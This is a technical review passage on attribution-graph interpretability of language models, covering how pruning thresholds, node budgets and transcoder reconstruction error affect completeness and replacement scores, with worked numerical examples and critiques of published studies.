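When a thousand nodes have nearly equal strength, tiny differences determine which 200 the cumulative threshold drops. The pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a cumulative threshold of 95%, which typically keeps 200 to 700 of the original 600 to 5,000 features. It then combines these into 30 to 50 named supernodes.

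Of the pruning rules, the fixed cut-off is the most prone to discarding diffuse contributions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such a rule, dropping each edge whose absolute weight is below a small constant. Suppose an attention head copies the same information from n positions, giving each an attention weight of 1/n. If the edges through the head add up to 1, each edge also has a weight of 1/n. With a cut-off of 0.001, the graph keeps all of these edges when n is at most 1,000 and drops them all when n is larger, even though they still add up to 1.

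### Building only part of the graph

Both parts of the standard algorithm assume that someone has already computed the full graph. That takes one backward pass through the model for every active feature, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of features. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe an adaptive construction that computes only the most influential part:

1. Start at the output nodes and compute all edges into them.
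2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far. Nodes whose own inputs are still unknown count as errors, so paths end there.
3. Take the most influential of these unexplored nodes and compute the edges into them.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the graph has a set number of explored nodes.

Building a graph adaptively under a node budget can miss important features that pruning a full graph would keep. Suppose an early feature supplies 60% of the input to each of a hundred later features, and each of those has an influence of 0.5% on the output. In the full graph, the early feature has an influence of 100 × 0.5% × 0.6 = 30% and ranks near the top. The adaptive method explores the nodes with the highest estimated influence first, and it counts the early feature's influence only through later features it has already explored. After it has explored ten of them, its estimate is 3%,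 which moves the early feature up the queue but is still a tenth of the true value. If the method reaches its node budget before it gets to the early feature, the graph will lack one of the most influential features.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a budget of this kind in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which studies whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. For instance, it tests whether a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it has already planned the word "accountant". They computed inputs for at most 7,500 feature nodes, periodically re-estimating influence to choose the most influential ones. They reasoned that the remaining nodes are unlikely to be important and that larger graphs fit poorly in memory. They then pruned the graphs for display at the usual thresholds of 80% and 98%.

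The cap is more than enough for a prompt of one or two sentences, but at Haiku's density it covers only about 3% of the feature nodes of a 1,000-token prompt. It removes almost no influence if a few hundred nodes hold nearly all of it. If all nodes have equal influence, the cap keeps only 3% of the total. An 80% rule applied to the capped graph alone would then reduce that to about 2.6%, though the graph would have the same "80%" label as in the first case.

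The planning study also gives a reason not to equate low influence with low importance. Only a modest share of the influence ran through the features for the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the rest ran through features that recognize the need for an article and raise "a" and "an" alike. Yet when they switched off the planning features, the models did worse on the prompts that require "an". Influence measures the effect on a token's logit, whereas the choice between two tokens depends on the difference between their logits. A feature that raises both logits equally doesn't affect the choice, but it can still rank above a feature that does.

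### The same threshold on two kinds of target

Research on image generation allows a comparison between pruned graphs in which influence is concentrated and those in which it is evenly spread. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into a picture in four steps. The model processes the prompt and the picture in two parallel streams, with 512 positions for text and 1,024 for image patches. Each graph explains the value of one feature in one stream, rather than an output token.

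Mazur and colleagues' procedure combines all three types of rule. It explores at most 1,000 nodes and ignores edges weaker than 0.001. It then merges all copies of a feature at different positions into one node and applies the 80% and 98% thresholds, separately for sources in each stream. They count features that the procedure found but did not explore as "truncation errors", separate from the transcoders' own reconstruction errors. This helps diagnose whether a graph had too small a budget, in which case truncation errors dominate, or needs better transcoders, in which case reconstruction errors do.

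| Median per graph | 51 image targets | 35 text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes before merging positions | 10,356 | 4,092 |
| Nodes after merging | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes after pruning | 310 | 493 |
| Edges after pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Before pruning, the image graphs were more than twice as large as the text graphs, but afterward they were smaller. Mazur and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of influence. A few strong nodes account for 80% of the influence among image features, while influence is spread more evenly among text features, so the same threshold keeps more of them. A cumulative threshold should behave this way, and the result shows that the number of positions alone does not determine the size of a pruned graph. Edge weights among the surviving features fit this explanation less well, since they were slightly more unequal for text (a Gini coefficient of 0.52,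 where 0 means perfect equality) than for images (0.49). However, the text graphs keep more low-influence features, which could by itself make their edge weights more unequal.

Merging positions before pruning protects a feature that acts weakly at many positions, because its contributions are added together before the ranking. The cut-off of 0.001 comes earlier, though, and applies to each position separately. This should leave part of the target's value unaccounted for, and Mazur and colleagues observed that type of loss in real graphs. Before any merging or pruning, the median missing amount was 3.10 for image targets and 1.25 for text targets. They relate this to the spread of contributions over positions, since a typical merged edge combines about five separate contributions in image graphs and three in text graphs.

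Their measure of what is missing keeps the signs. Without any cut-offs, the edges into a target would add up exactly to its pre-activation h minus a constant b that collects the biases. The relative error of a graph is

δ = | Σ A(s→target) − (h − b) | / | h − b |

The median signed sum rose from 6.5% before pruning to 10.9% after it for image targets, and from 4.2% to 8.3% for text targets. Pruning discards a fifth of the influence in each stream but changed the median by only about four percentage points.

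This small change can understate how much pruning removed. Positive and negative losses cancel, so if pruning removes edges of +6 and −4, the sum changes by only 2, although the removed effects total 10 in absolute value. The measure also covers only the edges that enter the target directly, so δ stays the same if pruning removes edges further upstream.

Cancellation can make a graph look better after pruning. Suppose h − b is 50 and the edges add up to 53 because the cut-off removed small negative contributions. If pruning then removes edges worth +2, the sum falls to 51 and δ falls from 6% to 2%. Mazur and colleagues saw such improvements on some targets and regard them as an artifact of the measure. Errors can also cancel in averages over graphs. For text targets, the amount lost to the early cut-offs averages 0.7% of h − b if positive and negative errors offset each other, but 5.1% if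 their absolute values are averaged.

Raising the budget from 500 to 1,500 explored nodes helped a little on 30 targets. The pruned graphs doubled in size, from 317 to 652 nodes on average, and the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of removing the first feature from the model rose from 0.658 to 0.691. This suggests that the extra nodes add little. But the test removes one feature at a time and considers only the 30 most influential features in each graph, so it could not detect the combined effect of hundreds of weak features.

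### How much depends on the analyst's thresholds

If influence fell off sharply after the important nodes, the exact threshold would hardly matter. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tested how much it does matter by computing attribution graphs once and pruning them repeatedly with different settings. The models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the prompts were short ones such as "The capital of France is". For one representative graph, three settings gave the following results:

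| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges kept | "Influence retained" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |

Modest changes in the thresholds changed the number of edges by a factor of forty. Parekh calls the edges that appear under all settings the consensus and proposes reporting them as the stable core of the explanation. With these three settings, the consensus is just the 625 edges that the tightest setting keeps. The two looser settings keep all of those edges too, so their agreement adds no information.

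The same nesting explains why the graphs seem to overlap so little. Parekh measures overlap by dividing the number of edges that two graphs share by the number that appear in either, and finds values between 0.025 and 0.27. These values are the ratios of the graphs' sizes, such as 625 to 25,478, because the settings rank edges in the same order and differ only in how many they keep.

A more troubling instability appears across a grid of 25 settings over a similar range, where only 180 edges survived every setting. The strictest setting in the grid is the one that kept 625 edges, so 445 of those edges disappeared under at least one looser setting that was supposed to keep more. This is probably because the algorithm recomputes all shares after removing nodes. When more nodes remain, each input of a node has a smaller share, so an edge that ranked high among few inputs can fall below the threshold.

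In the three-setting comparison, the 625 consensus edges carried 47% of the influence that Parekh assigns to individual edges. Another 6,214 edges, each missing from at least one setting, carried 45%. Parekh interprets these as alternative pathways to the same output. They could equally be the weaker part of a single mechanism, since their position in the ranking sets them apart. Either way, choosing the tightest setting would discard nearly half of the edge influence on a five-word prompt.

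The score for influence retained looks much better, at 0.78 for that setting. To compute it, Parekh recalculates the shares within the pruned graph so that each node's surviving inputs again add up to 1. If a node has ten equal inputs and pruning removes nine, the last one counts as the whole input. When every node's inputs add up to 1, the total influence equals the average path length, so the score mainly compares path lengths before and after pruning. A graph that had lost most of its diffuse inputs could still score close to 1 if the remaining paths were as long as before.

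Parekh also tested the consensus on the models by setting half of the internal activations to zero and then restoring some of them. In 17 of 20 prompts, restoring activations at the consensus nodes recovered more of the correct token's logit than restoring comparable ones elsewhere. When the damaged activations came from another prompt, the same was true in 13 of 20, which is compatible with chance. The first result supports the view that the top of the ranking matters. Neither experiment restored the pruned edges as a group, so the study doesn't show whether the model depends on them.

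## How reconstruction error adds up over positions

Even an unpruned graph leaves part of the computation unexplained, because transcoders only approximate the MLP layers and error nodes supply the rest. Ameisen and colleagues call what the transcoders miss the "dark matter" of the model's mechanisms and attribute it partly to having too few features to cover every concept the model may know.

A longer prompt has more error nodes, but whether more error reaches the output depends on how the errors combine. Errors can compound over layers, because one layer's error distorts the input to the next. They also sum over positions, because an attention head moves information from many tokens to one, along with their errors. The number of layers is fixed, so only the sum over positions depends directly on prompt length.

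### Compounding over layers

Compounding is easiest to see in a replacement model without error terms, where every layer works on the flawed output of the layers before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer multiplies the error it inherits by a factor g and adds 0.1 of its own, all in the same direction:

E(ℓ) = g · E(ℓ−1) + 0.1

After 17 layers the error is 0.49 if g is 0.8, 1.7 if g is 1, and 10.6 if g is 1.2. Each layer adds the same error in all three cases, so a transcoder's accuracy at individual layers doesn't determine how well the whole replacement model works.

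Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, measured how much reconstruction error changes the predictions of Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained a transcoder for each layer and compared the original model's predictions with those of the replacement model on ten samples. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence was 46.96 without error nodes and 0.0014 with them. They present this 99.997% reduction as evidence that a faithful approximation needs error nodes.

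Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,000. If the reported divergence of 46.96 uses the same units and refers to single tokens, the transcoders on their own did far worse than uniform guessing. Each transcoder had only 4,096 features, fewer than the 11,008 neurons in the layer it replaced, so the result is weak evidence of how larger transcoders would perform.

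The figure of 0.0014 is near zero by construction, because the error nodes restore the true MLP output whatever the transcoder produces. A transcoder that output only zeros would score just as well, since the error nodes would carry the entire MLP output. The small remainder probably comes from rounding. The ablation therefore shows only how much the replacement relies on its error nodes.

Error terms stop reconstruction error from compounding because they give every layer exactly the input it had in the original model. This holds only while the local replacement model is unperturbed. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed it, its differences from the original model grew from layer to layer.

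The loss of explanation still compounds with each step back from the output. Suppose every node gets 80% of its gross input from features and 20% from error nodes. Then 80% of the influence can be traced back one step, 64% two steps, and only 33% five steps. The other two thirds ends at error nodes, even though all the numbers in the graph are exact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* similarly warns that errors compound over long chains of reasoning.

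### What an error node hides

As of March 2025, the largest CLTs had normalized errors of 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku. A normalized error is usually the squared error divided by the squared size or variance of the true output. If these two were calculated that way, the typical error is about 34% as large as the output for 18L and 47% as large for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues lowered the error for 18L by adding features to the CLT, while the number of active features per token stayed roughly constant. Both normalized errors are averages over tokens, so they don't show whether the error is much larger at some positions than at others.

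An error node records how much the transcoder missed but not what caused it, so an error at one position can hide a cause at another. Suppose a review calls a hotel "hardly a triumph", and the model detects the sarcasm at the word "triumph". If the transcoder has no feature for sarcasm, the graph shows an error node at "triumph" lowering the predicted rating. In the model, the word "hardly" caused this effect, but the graph doesn't show this because error nodes have no incoming edges. The inputs to the rating still add up correctly.

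In the most extreme published case, error nodes kept Ameisen and colleagues from tracing the source of a model's refusal. The prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling: "Write an office macro TAhT SEaRChEs fOS AND EtEIaFTxLRS pASWORdS". Features related to refusal were active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The researchers don't find this surprising, since the prompt looks nothing like typical text and the CLT was likely to predict the model's activity poorly.

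The request is one line long, so the problem was unfamiliar text rather than length. Length may still raise the risk. If one passage in a hundred is this unfamiliar, a prompt with a hundred passages has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The harm to the graph depends on whether the output draws on that passage.

### Summation over positions

A simple calculation shows what happens when one attention head collects errors from many positions. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it rests on these assumptions:

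- The head attends equally to n positions, so each has a weight of 1/n, and the attention pattern is fixed.
- At each position, the transcoder's features send a signal of 1 toward some later target feature.
- The reconstruction error at position i adds ε(i) to that signal. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The target then receives

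(1/n) · Σ (1 + ε(i)) = 1 + (1/n) · Σ ε(i)

The signal is 1 at any prompt length. The sum of n independent errors, each with variance 1, has variance n. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the net error has variance 1/n and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.1 at 100 positions.

The gross error is the weighted sum of the absolute errors, (1/n) · Σ |ε(i)|. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The gross error averages n such values, so it stays near 0.8 however long the prompt is.

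If all positions have the same error δ, the average is simply δ, and the net error doesn't shrink at all. Between these extremes, suppose that the errors at any two positions have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the net error is then

√( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

| Positions | Gross error, average | Net error, independent | Net error, correlation of 0.1 | Net error, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
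| 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

A weak correlation between the errors at different positions makes little difference over ten positions, but over a thousand it makes the net error ten times as large as it would be with independent errors. Beyond about a hundred positions, almost all of the remaining error is the part that the positions share.

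For a single head, the total error does not grow with the number of positions in any of these cases. The head's attention weights sum to one, so it averages over positions, and each error node counts for less as more are added. The error can still grow relative to the signal. For example, if a head attends equally to 100 positions with independent errors of size 1, and only one position carries a signal, also of size 1, the target receives a signal of 0.01 and a net error of 0.1.

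A head that has learned to find the relevant token would not weight all positions equally. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their sum under unequal weights w(i) has a standard deviation of √(Σ w(i)²). This equals 1/√N_eff, where N_eff = 1/Σ w(i)² is the effective number of contributors. If a head gives 90% of its attention to one position and divides the rest evenly among 99 others, N_eff is 1.2 and the net error is 0.90. Hardly any of the error cancels, but nearly all of it comes from one position, so a reader knows where to look for it. Diffuse attention allows more cancellation but leaves the remaining error scattered over the whole prompt.

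Influence scores use absolute values, so they are the same whether or not errors cancel. With a signal of 1 and a gross error of 0.8, error nodes account for 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the target's input in every row and column of the table. Removing the errors at all 100 positions would typically change the target's input by only 0.08 if the errors are independent, but by 0.8 if they are identical.

The edges in an unpruned graph have signs, so researchers can check directly whether errors cancel. They can add up all edges from error nodes into a target, then divide the absolute value of that sum by the sum of the edges' absolute values. Under the assumptions above, the ratio is about 1/√n for independent errors and exactly 1 for identical ones. A real target receives errors through many heads and layers, so its ratio would cover all of those routes.

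### Whether errors cancel in real models

The best-known studies of whether such errors are random or structured concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE reconstructs a model's activations from features, whereas a transcoder computes a layer's output from its input. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and then with random vectors at the same distance from the true activations. The reconstructions changed next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, so the errors tend to lie in directions that affect later layers more than random directions do.

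Later that year, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. They also found that larger SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

These findings make full cancellation unlikely. If part of the error at each position is a fixed linear function of the activation there, the head's average of that part is the same function of the average activation. Tokens in one document share a language, a subject and often a format, so their average activation doesn't approach zero as the document gets longer, and the average of this part of the error generally doesn't either. Training can correct an error common to all text by adding a constant to the output, but a constant can't correct an error common only to the tokens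 of one document. This is an inference, since neither study measured how errors at different positions correlate, and errors in transcoders may behave differently.

The scrambled request suggests another reason to expect correlated errors. Reconstruction error is the part of the true output that the transcoder missed, so it can be signal, although the calculation above treats it as noise. Few features were active on the scrambled tokens, so whatever information about the request the model computed there was probably in the error nodes. If those errors had cancelled, little would have been left to trigger the refusal.

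When a transcoder lacks a feature for some concept, its reconstruction is missing the same thing at every position where the concept appears. Errors are therefore likely to be strongly correlated in a long report on an obscure subject, and should be closer to independent in a long, varied collection of familiar texts. Real prompts probably fall in between, and the table shows that even a modest correlation keeps the error from averaging out. One response is to use the turn-averaged SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which have one error per conversation turn instead of one per token.

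### Error influence as a warning sign

If error nodes have a large influence, that might also be a sign that the model itself is struggling. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, used this idea to predict whether individual lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B-it were correct. They built an attribution graph for each line with per-layer transcoders and calculated the ratio

η = Σ |edges from error nodes| / Σ |edges from feature nodes|

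They interpret a high ratio as a sign that opaque heuristics, rather than interpretable steps, drive the computation. They fed the ratio into a classifier along with many other properties of the graph, such as the number of nodes and how densely they connect. GPT-4o judged which lines were correct.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. Methods based on the model's output probabilities scored between 0.43 and 0.58. The graphs therefore contain some information about correctness, but the classifier was scored as a whole, so these results can't be used to determine how much of that information comes from error nodes.

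A classifier trained on Java reached only 0.55 on Python. It should have transferred better if heavy reliance on error nodes were a strong, general symptom of faulty reasoning. Error nodes also dominated the graph for the scrambled request, although the model responded sensibly. An error node measures the transcoder's failure to reproduce the model, which can happen even when the model is working well.

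In *CodeCircuit*, the classifier's AUROC for Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute this to the richer internal activity that longer sequences produce. Another possible explanation is that the classifier partly learned each line's position in the program. Later lines have more text before them and so more active features, and the number of active features differed between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation. If later lines are wrong more often, counting features would help predict errors without revealing anything about how the model reasons.

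Like influence, the ratio does not show whether errors cancel. In the calculation with one attention head, it is 0.8 at every prompt length in both cases. It also counts an error edge in full even if the edge's target has no effect on the output.

### Tracing neurons instead

Reconstruction error disappears if researchers trace the model's own neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, propose. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum over its neurons,

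y = Σ h(u) · d(u)

where h(u) is the activation of neuron u and d(u) is the fixed vector that it writes to the residual stream. Nothing is left over for an error node to carry, and every neuron has inputs that a researcher can trace further back.

Arora and colleagues respond to the usual objection to using neurons, which is that they are hard to interpret and too many of them take part in any behaviour. They argue that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector when they should have used the neurons' activations. Switching to activations made circuits about a hundred times smaller, and relevance patching (RelP), a better attribution method, closed the remaining gap to SAE features.

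They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 sentence pairs to select neurons, then tested the selection on 40 other pairs by setting every unselected neuron to its average activation. With about 200 neurons selected, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of that preference. The model has about 459,000 neurons per token.

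The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to preserve a little over 80% of the preference. A person can't read that many edges, even for a sentence of a few words.

RelP also makes approximations. It scores all neurons in one backward pass by holding attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, as attribution graphs do. In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which first goes through a gating function. RelP treats part of that function as a constant and splits the credit for the product equally, so if the two numbers are 2 and 3, each gets 3 of the 6. The scores add up correctly, but the equal split is a convention. Neuron graphs have no reconstruction error, but they don't show what determined the quantities RelP holds fixed.

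Whether people can interpret the neurons is a separate question, and opinion on it shifted in late 2026. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything* (2026). A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

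Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is more sceptical. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron whose main function is harmless could have a different effect in combination with others.

### The loss moves into the threshold

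Neuron tracing needs a cut-off because no one can read a graph with hundreds of thousands of neurons per token. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues kept only neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. This left 257 neurons on the Dallas question, from which they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

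This fixed cut-off applies to each neuron at each position separately, so it tends to discard contributions spread over many positions. For example, it keeps a neuron that supplies 20% of the target in equal parts from 40 positions (0.5% each), but drops one that supplies the same 20% from 50 positions (0.4% each). Taken literally, the published formula also drops every neuron that lowers the target, however strongly.

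*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the interpretation of such graphs and uses the same 0.5% cut-off by default. It groups neurons with similar causes and effects only after applying the cut-off, so the grouping, like hand-made supernodes, cannot recover weak contributions that have already been removed.

The same paper provides evidence that distant text contributes to neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced what activated them in passages of up to 128 tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the input came from further back. The measurement doesn't show whether that input came from one distant token or many, and a cut-off on single contributions would remove it only if it came from many.

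A second kind of threshold applies to activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues included raw neurons as a baseline but set activations below a threshold to zero, because stronger activations are easier to interpret. They chose the threshold that made neurons about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. At comparable interpretability, both kinds of transcoder reproduced the model much better than these neurons did. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison left out the obvious alternative of keeping all neurons and tracing them with the same gradient-based method.

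Keeping every neuron makes the reconstruction exact, but it also keeps the weak activations that are hardest to interpret. Evidence that neurons are interpretable tends to concern their strong activations. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which short descriptions of neurons predicted their strong activations.

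On a long prompt, a contribution can be weak simply because attention is spread over many tokens. The neuron behind it may be strongly active and easy to interpret, and be left out only because its contribution falls below the cut-off.

The test on subject–verb agreement was very unlikely to reveal such a loss. Its prompts are a few words long, and one noun determines the answer. Comparing two forms of the same verb also cancels anything that raises both equally, and setting neurons to their average activation preserves whatever they contribute to all sentences of that type. Success with 200 neurons on this task doesn't imply that 200 would be enough for a behaviour that depends on the tone of a long document.

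Tracing neurons therefore turns reconstruction error into a pruning problem, which is easier to work on. RelP scores every neuron before the cut-off applies, so researchers can add up the discarded scores in each layer, with and without signs, and report how much is missing. They can also recover contributions by lowering the cut-off, or by merging a neuron's instances at different positions before applying it, and then trace those contributions back to the words that caused them. Contributions inside an error node can't be traced this way at any threshold, and the only remedy is a better transcoder.

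## Completeness and replacement scores, and what they miss

Reconstruction error and pruning both reduce how much of the output a graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues measure this reduction with two scores between 0 and 1, the completeness score and the replacement score. They use the scores to track improvements in their transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method performs poorly, but not as quantities to optimize. Later studies report the same scores as evidence of how much their graphs explain.

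### Definitions and a worked example

Write I(t) for a node's influence, with I = 1 for the output, and r(t) for the share of its gross input that comes directly from error nodes. The scores are

replacement = Σ I(tokens) / ( Σ I(tokens) + Σ I(error nodes) )

completeness = Σ I(t) · (1 − r(t)) / Σ I(t), over the output and all features

The completeness and replacement scores are easier to picture using the random walk backward from the output, introduced in the discussion of pruning. Every walk ends at a token or an error node, since neither has inputs. The replacement score is the fraction of walks that end at a token, and the completeness score is the fraction of steps that don't land on an error node.

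This example uses a six-node graph, with invented numbers, for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The output "Austin" gets 80% of its gross input from a "say Austin" feature. The "say Austin" feature gets 50% from a "Texas" feature and 30% from the token "capital". The "Texas" feature gets 80% from the token "Dallas". One error node supplies the remaining 20% to each of these three nodes.

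| Node | Influence | Share of input from the error node |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" output | 1 | 20% |
| "say Austin" feature | 0.8 | 20% |
| "Texas" feature | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 20% |
| "capital" token | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | No inputs |
| "Dallas" token | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | No inputs |
| Error node | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 | No inputs |

The two tokens have a total influence of 0.56 and the error node has 0.44, so the replacement score is 0.56. Every node with inputs gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, so the completeness score is 0.80.

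### Why the scores diverge

A walk can land on an error node only once, because it ends there. The fraction of walks that end in error is therefore the average number of steps per walk, L, times the fraction of steps that land on an error node:

1 − replacement = L · (1 − completeness)

In the example, L is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and 2.2 × 0.20 = 0.44. Long chains lower the replacement score but not the completeness score. With a loss of 20% at every step, 41% of the influence remains after four steps, while completeness stays at 0.80.

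Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types of transcoder on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". The table adds the number of steps the formula implies and the average path lengths they report for another prompt, the Copenhagen analogy.

| | Completeness | Replacement | Implied steps | Path length, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.95 | 2.3 |
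| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The per-layer transcoders lose only slightly more at each step, 22% against 20%, but their replacement score is much lower because influence passes through more steps. The last two columns shouldn't match exactly, since the prompts differ. The reported lengths also count only paths that reach a token, while the implied steps include walks that stop early at an error node. In both columns, the per-layer paths are about one and a half times as long.

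Most of the CLT's advantage in replacement score thus comes from shorter paths. If those paths leave out steps the model performs, as may happen with the loop of Copenhagen and Denmark features, the replacement score goes up while the graph becomes less faithful.

The formula for the replacement score doesn't include the number of positions. Each target's input shares add up to 1 however many error nodes there are, so a longer prompt lowers the score only if it makes the chains longer or raises the share of input that comes from error nodes.

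### Counting pruned nodes as errors

In an unpruned graph, both scores measure only reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors so that the scores also reflect what pruning removes. If pruning removes the "Texas" feature from the example, half of the input to "say Austin" becomes error and the path back to "Dallas" disappears. Completeness falls from 0.80 to 0.58 and replacement from 0.56 to 0.24, although the transcoder is as accurate as before.

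Under this convention, the scores reflect the loss of diffuse contributions. If 500 weak features supply half of a target's input and pruning removes them all, the target's error share rises by 50 percentage points. Parekh's measure of retained influence does not reflect this loss because it rescales the remaining inputs to 100%.

A single score for a pruned graph doesn't separate transcoder error from what was lost in pruning. A completeness of 0.70 could come from a poor transcoder and no pruning, or from a perfect transcoder and heavy pruning. A researcher would need a better transcoder in the first case and a higher pruning threshold in the second. Studies should therefore report scores from both before and after pruning.

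In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues examined the trade-off between the two losses on GPT-2 by training CLTs with different numbers of active features and pruning the resulting graphs to different degrees. For a given final graph size, the best replacement scores came from transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as remained in the final graph. Scores were worse for transcoders sparse enough to need no pruning and for those that needed much heavier pruning. Some pruning is therefore less harmful than training a transcoder to be very sparse, at least on the short prompts they used.

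They count error differently, which can hide what pruning loses. When pruning removes a node, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, and only then take absolute values. Suppose a target receives +6 from one feature, +2 from another, and −2 from the error node at the second feature's layer and position. The error share is 2/10, or 20%. Pruning the second feature adds its +2 to the error node's −2, so the error share drops to zero. If the pruned feature counted as a separate error, the share would be 40%. Contributions from different positions can't cancel this way, so losses scattered across the positions of a long prompt still count in full.

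Features beyond a node cap raise the same issue. Ameisen and colleagues count unexplored nodes as errors when they build a graph adaptively. A tool could instead leave out the features beyond its cap and rescale the remaining inputs to add up to 100%. If a target gets 30% of its input from features under the cap, 60% from features beyond it and 10% from error nodes, such a tool would attribute 75% of the input to features instead of 30%. Longer prompts put more features beyond the cap, so this choice matters more for them.

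### The prompts behind the published scores

The averages in *Circuit Tracing* were computed on 260 short sequences from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. The longest of five randomly chosen examples has 24 words. A typical one is "arrangement, the optical fiber 104 is optically", which continues with "coupled". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses 30 prompts selected in the same way and describes the target tokens as rare and non-repeated. If the original selection also excluded repeated tokens, the averages leave out cases in which the model copies its answer from the prompt, which long documents make more likely.

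Later work extended the scores to open models. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, scored graphs for the Dallas question on Gemma-2-2B. Their pipeline grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight named supernodes, and only grouped features count as explanation in the scores. For comparison, they scored a graph where a person had grouped 21 features into five supernodes.

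In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method fixes the number of active features for each token but lets the number in each layer vary. They scored graphs for 100 prompts and compared the method with BatchTopK, which fixes the total for a whole batch of tokens. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for training CLTs, gives approximate scores for two smaller models.

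| Source | Model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo, human grouping | Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Birardi and Paulo, automatic grouping | Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, BatchTopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, new method | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The automatic grouping of the Dallas graph has a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the human grouping, but it uses 22 times as many features. The human grouping is small enough to take in at a glance, but it accounts for less than a third of the influence, even though the prompt is only a few words long.

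The rows are hard to compare. The transcoders in *CLT-Forge* leave 20% to 30% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, while the largest CLT for 18L had a normalized error of 11.5%. Yet *CLT-Forge* reports much higher scores than the 0.80 and 0.61 for the "telephone" prompt. Easier prompts could explain the difference, since the example in *CLT-Forge* is "The opposite of 'large' is", with a replacement score of 0.77. GPT-2 also has fewer layers than 18L, which tends to shorten paths.

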